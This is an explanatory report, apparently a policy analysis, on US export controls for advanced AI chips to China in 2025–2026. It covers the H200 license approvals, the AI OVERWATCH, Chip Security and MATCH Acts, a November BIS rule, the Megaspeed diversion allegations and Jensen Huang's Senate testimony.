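The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the total, and the Defense Department has identified all of them as having ties to the Chinese military. Those ties made the approvals hard to defend in Congress after the committee published them in November. The ties don't show that the military would use the chips, and Nvidia has said that the Chinese military hasn't bought them.

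Chinese companies received far fewer chips than BIS approved. Nvidia said the licenses had drawn little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November the company said it had made only "limited shipments" and had stopped them, although it still had approvals. It also complained that the review had taken more than six months.

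So the H200 decision probably added much less to China's computing power than either side expected. Low sales also weaken the argument that legal access keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But these figures cover only licensed sales of this kind of chip, and the controversy in November was mainly about other chips, in data centers outside China.

### From the SAFE Act to the AI OVERWATCH Act

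On December 4, 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act to prevent a decision like this one. For 30 months, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to deny any license to export chips to China that were more advanced than those it already allowed. Trump approved the H200 four days later, and Congress turned to a more complicated bill.

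Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. His committee approved it by 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, according to American Compass. Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30 with Cotton, Ricketts, Warren and two other Democrats. The Senate bill follows the GAIN AI Act in sponsorship and in much of its wording.

The Senate bill divides chips into two groups. "Covered" chips include everything in BIS's categories 3A090 and 4A090, plus any chip that passes the TPP, density or bandwidth tests from Banks's revised GAIN AI bill. The bandwidth test brings in the H20. "Restricted" chips are the most powerful covered chips, and BIS would have to deny every license for them. A chip is restricted if it has:

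- a TPP of at least 21,000
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21
- a TPP of at least 4,800, if the maker first marketed it after January 1, 2026. (Two lower TPP limits also apply to new chips that have a high enough density.)

The first limit matches the one in BIS's January rule, so the bill would write part of the administration's policy into law. The H200 is below that limit and barely passes the density test, with a density of 19.4 (its TPP of 15,832 divided by its area of 814 square millimeters).

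The bill's test for new chips is stricter than the January rule. Nvidia had repeatedly designed chips for China just under the US limits, and the bill would stop it from releasing a new one near the level of the H200. The B30A, the Blackwell chip Nvidia was developing for China in 2025, would be restricted if it went on sale now.

| Chip | Category | During the temporary ban | After the temporary ban |
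|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Covered, because of its memory bandwidth | Denied | License possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | Covered | Denied | License possible after notice to Congress |
| B30A, if Nvidia began selling it | Restricted, as a new chip above 4,800 | Denied | Denied |
| Nvidia's best Blackwell chips | Restricted, as chips above 21,000 | Denied | Denied |

### How long the bans would last

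The temporary ban in the April text covers every chip in the table. Until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", BIS would have to reject any application within one business day. The strategy would have to assess, among other things, how many chips China can make and whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips. The second question is central to the dispute between Nvidia and its critics.

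The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it in a month and end the temporary ban two weeks later to allow H200 sales, or put it off indefinitely to block them. The bill would also terminate all existing licenses for these chips, so Nvidia and AMD would have to apply again for anything they hadn't shipped.

The ban on restricted chips would last longer. BIS could not change the definition until 24 months after the Commerce Secretary submitted the strategy. Even then, it would have to find that the change would not harm national security, consult Congress and win a majority vote of a committee drawn from several departments.

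In July, the version for the defense bill shortened the ban on chips like Nvidia's Blackwells from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted. The two years were probably the waiting period before BIS could loosen the ban. If so, the ban would not expire after 18 months, but BIS would gain the power to loosen it. This fits later descriptions of a ban lasting "at least" 18 months.

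### What Congress and American buyers would get

Once the temporary ban ended, BIS would have to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice before approving any sale of covered chips to a Chinese company. The period would be 60 days for notices sent between July 10 and September 7, when Congress takes its summer break. BIS would also have to give the committees the application, the buyer's name, the number of chips and its reasoning.

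The April text gives Congress time to object but no special way to stop a sale. To stop one, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. If the notice requirement had been in force in 2026, members would have learned about the Alibaba and Tencent licenses before BIS granted them.

BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the "defense industrial base", including the availability of covered chips and their main components to Americans. This requirement is what remains of the GAIN AI Act's protection for American buyers.

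| | GAIN AI Act, as the Senate passed it | AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies that Americans have enough chips | The exporter | BIS, with other departments |
| Test | No backlog of American requests | No harm to availability for Americans |
| Right to buy the chips first | Yes | No |
| Most powerful chips | Allowed if the exporter could certify and BIS agreed | Banned |
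| Notice to Congress | None | 30 days |

The new test avoids most of the earlier bill's practical problems. Nvidia wouldn't have to post notices, reveal its prices or predict demand, and an American customer couldn't block a sale by placing a small order. But the test is also much weaker, because an administration that wants to approve a sale has little reason to find fault with its own certification. Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia would have risked penalties for a false certification.

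Another certification could be much stricter. BIS would have to state that the sale wouldn't hurt the American lead over China in total installed computing power. Read literally, this would block every sale, since each chip sent to China narrows the lead a little. A more natural reading would block only sales large enough to matter. The text allows either reading, so BIS could choose between them until a court or Congress intervened.

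The bill also kept the exemption for trusted American companies, and fixed the apparent drafting mistake in Banks's 2025 version of it.

### The revised Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26. On June 28, Huizenga (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* for the House defense bill. The amendment is less strict than the location-checking bill he introduced in 2025.

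The Commerce Department would first study the available methods and report to Congress within 210 days. It would propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. The regulations would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a country under an American arms embargo, or to another destination the Secretary named. This is narrower than verifying a chip's location, so a chip that moved from Japan to Germany might not be flagged.

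The permitted methods are much the same as in Huizenga's 2025 amendment, but the department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might require only a signed statement from a well-known cloud company in London, but regular checks for a new customer in Malaysia.

Like the 2025 version, the text neither requires nor forbids kill switches. Some requirements became optional. The Secretary "may" require companies to report failed checks and "may" add stronger protections after later studies. The 2025 version made those protections mandatory if the Secretary found them appropriate. The new text is tougher in one respect, since breaking its rules would count as a violation of ECRA and carry that law's penalties.

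The Secretary could still waive the requirements, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice instead of seven.

The version in the final defense package would direct the department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Allowing either method suggests the flexible approach survived.

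### The MATCH Act and chipmaking machines

The MATCH Act deals with the machines that Chinese companies need to make their own chips. Ricketts introduced the Senate version with Schumer, Idaho Republican Jim Risch and New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 36 to 8 on April 22. The Senate package contained a stronger version, according to American Compass.

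American companies make some of these machines, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan are also major suppliers. If only American companies stop selling to China, their foreign competitors can take the business. The bill would therefore have the Commerce and State Departments press allied governments to adopt matching controls. If those governments didn't, the United States would apply its own export controls to their companies. According to Faisal, the negotiated text would give allies 150 days to act.

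Repairs matter as well as new sales, because a factory full of ASML equipment will gradually lose output without constant maintenance. An earlier draft would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China. The negotiators softened this to let ASML continue the work with American permission.

Of the three bills, the MATCH Act bears most directly on Huang's argument that chip controls help Huawei, because that argument is weaker if Huawei can't buy the machines. The act therefore strengthens the case for the other two bills. It also puts more of the cost on allies. ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and the Dutch government objected to the bill on the company's behalf. Ordering an ally's company to stop a sale that its own government permits could damage the cooperation that the controls rely on, a point American industry groups also made.

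The House committee's votes reflect this difference. Eight members opposed the MATCH Act, two opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and none opposed the Chip Security Act.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill stalls

News broke on July 14 that Wicker's manager's amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill would include all three bills, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The GAIN AI Act had entered the previous year's bill also through a manager's amendment.

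This time the Senate never voted on the package. That same afternoon, Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The bill was still stalled in September and looked certain to stay that way until after the November elections. By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

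Within days of the July news, China complained of harm to the supply chains that the chip industry depends on (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Roll Call quotes a similar Chinese statement about "the international economic and trade order".

The White House had not taken a public position on the bills in mid-July. By late August, both the White House and the tech industry opposed them, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). The right-leaning groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to Speaker Johnson and Majority Leader Scalise on August 27, asking them to accept the Senate's three provisions. The groups evidently remembered 2025, when House leaders most likely blocked the GAIN AI Act.

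Industry groups led by ITI wrote to congressional leaders on September 3, asking them to keep the bills out of the defense authorization. They argued that the Chip Security Act would do harm by "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology. Even a mild tracking requirement creates that impression, so redrafting the bill could not fully resolve their objection.

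Democrats used Xi's state visit to Washington in late September to criticize Trump's approach to export controls. Schumer said Trump was the first president to negotiate away export controls to China, and Warren said Congress should set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks that included tech executives. A White House spokesperson replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and accused Democrats of ignoring exports under Biden. The spokesperson didn't give Trump's position on the three bills in that reply.

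### Megaspeed and the change in Congress

In November, allegations about Jensen Huang and a Singapore company called Megaspeed made a stalled set of bills urgent. Megaspeed buys advanced chips and rents out their computing power, which Chinese companies use remotely. Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive amid allegations of an affair with a Megaspeed executive, according to PBS News. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former executive, Alice Huang, of having connections to Chinese intelligence, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). The reports describe no court finding against her.

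The suspected diversion mattered more for export policy. Derek Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites news reports that she had helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips. Nobody has shown how many chips, if any, left the data centers where they were supposed to be.

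Location checks don't prevent Chinese companies from remotely using chips that stay in place. The negotiators later added a limit on remote access, which McCormick backed, to the AI OVERWATCH Act. The limit would target Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centers, according to Faisal.

By November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had reported that the allegations were likely to help the three bills. Two days later, after Huang's exit, Speaker Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). House leaders had not given the GAIN AI Act similar encouragement a year earlier.

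The bills already had support months before the scandal, when the committees voted and the deal on the Senate package was reached. But they still needed the support of House leaders and the Senate Banking chairman, and the scandal made opposing the bills much more awkward.

### The Commerce rule of November 16

On November 16, before Congress could act, the administration announced its own restrictions in a 132-page BIS rule on AI chips in foreign data centers. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

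The rule is meant to stop companies based in arms-embargoed countries, including China, from training advanced AI models on American chips, wherever those chips are. Data centers, chip factories and exporters have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. In principle, the rule covers a Chinese company that rents computing power in Singapore as well as one that buys servers through a subsidiary there.

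It also requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales already under way got 90 days to obtain licenses, or until mid-February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

The administration had criticized the GAIN AI Act for burdening buyers in friendly countries, but its own rule now covered Singapore, which the Senate's text had exempted.

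BIS issued this as an "interim final rule", without taking public comments first, and could reverse it just as quickly. The rule also relies heavily on data centers to find out who their customers are. A Chinese company can rent through a foreign intermediary, and the data center may have little reason to look closely at a paying customer.

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on November 20 that the government needed no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC, adding that the government had curtailed remote access. However, he had also accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips out of China.

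### Nvidia starts requiring tracking software

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. The requirement applies to companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI computing, known as "neoclouds."

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer had defended tracking software only where the owner could choose whether to use it. Now Nvidia was requiring some owners to use it as a condition of doing business. This undercuts the industry's argument that mandatory tracking would make customers stop trusting American chips, since Nvidia evidently thought neoclouds would accept it.

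The software would help auditors find a missing server. It is less useful against a renter who uses another company to hide its identity, and Nvidia could drop the requirement once the pressure eased. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a requirement in place, although the department might accept a different kind of check.

### Huang's testimony

Huang was back as chief executive by early December. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump had called him twice during his absence, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. On December 3, he was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Warren had been asking for a public hearing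 since 2025.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and his prepared statement denied that the company had knowingly sold advanced chips to anyone who diverted them to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Nvidia could have followed the rules and still sold to customers who lied, but these statements don't establish how hard it looked for diversion.

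Huang's position on legislation had apparently changed too. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he didn't recall the comment, according to Faisal. The exchange suggests Huang had voiced some support for new controls, but it is weak evidence that he endorsed all three bills. Support for the general idea would not have been new either, since in December 2025 he said Americans should get the best chips first while opposing the bill that would have required it.

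Senators from both parties were hostile. Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on December 17. Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit "and why our government let him do that".

### Scott's approval

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, approved putting the three bills in the defense package shortly before he opened the hearing. Politico said this was the first time he had signaled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

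Scott's approval mattered because his committee oversees export controls. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, and he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, people familiar with the matter told the press, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). In his opening statement, Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

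Scott also complained in that statement about Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The November 16 rule already covered all three countries, so its announcement had not convinced him that legislation was unnecessary.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

According to Faisal, Bloomberg reported that leaders expected to release the defense package as soon as the week of Scott's endorsement. On December 6, Banks's office published remarks in which he still urged the Senate to pass it. He described the chip bills as "baked into that bill", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He called his own bill "SI Overwatch", using the administration's term for AI. The three bills were therefore part of an agreement among leaders but not yet law, because both chambers still had to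 approve the same text, and the president had to sign it or Congress had to override his veto.

Banks also told his audience that more than 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. In the survey he was citing, 57% wanted the government to strictly limit such sales and 36% didn't. His higher figure came from a more general question, on which 64% said that chip trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad.

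Trump's position was less settled than the leaders'. The White House had opposed the bills in August, and Bessent had said in November that no further limits on older chips were needed. The accounts of the December agreement mention neither a promise from Trump to sign the package nor a threat to veto it. A veto might not have stopped the bills, since Congress overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 NDAA.
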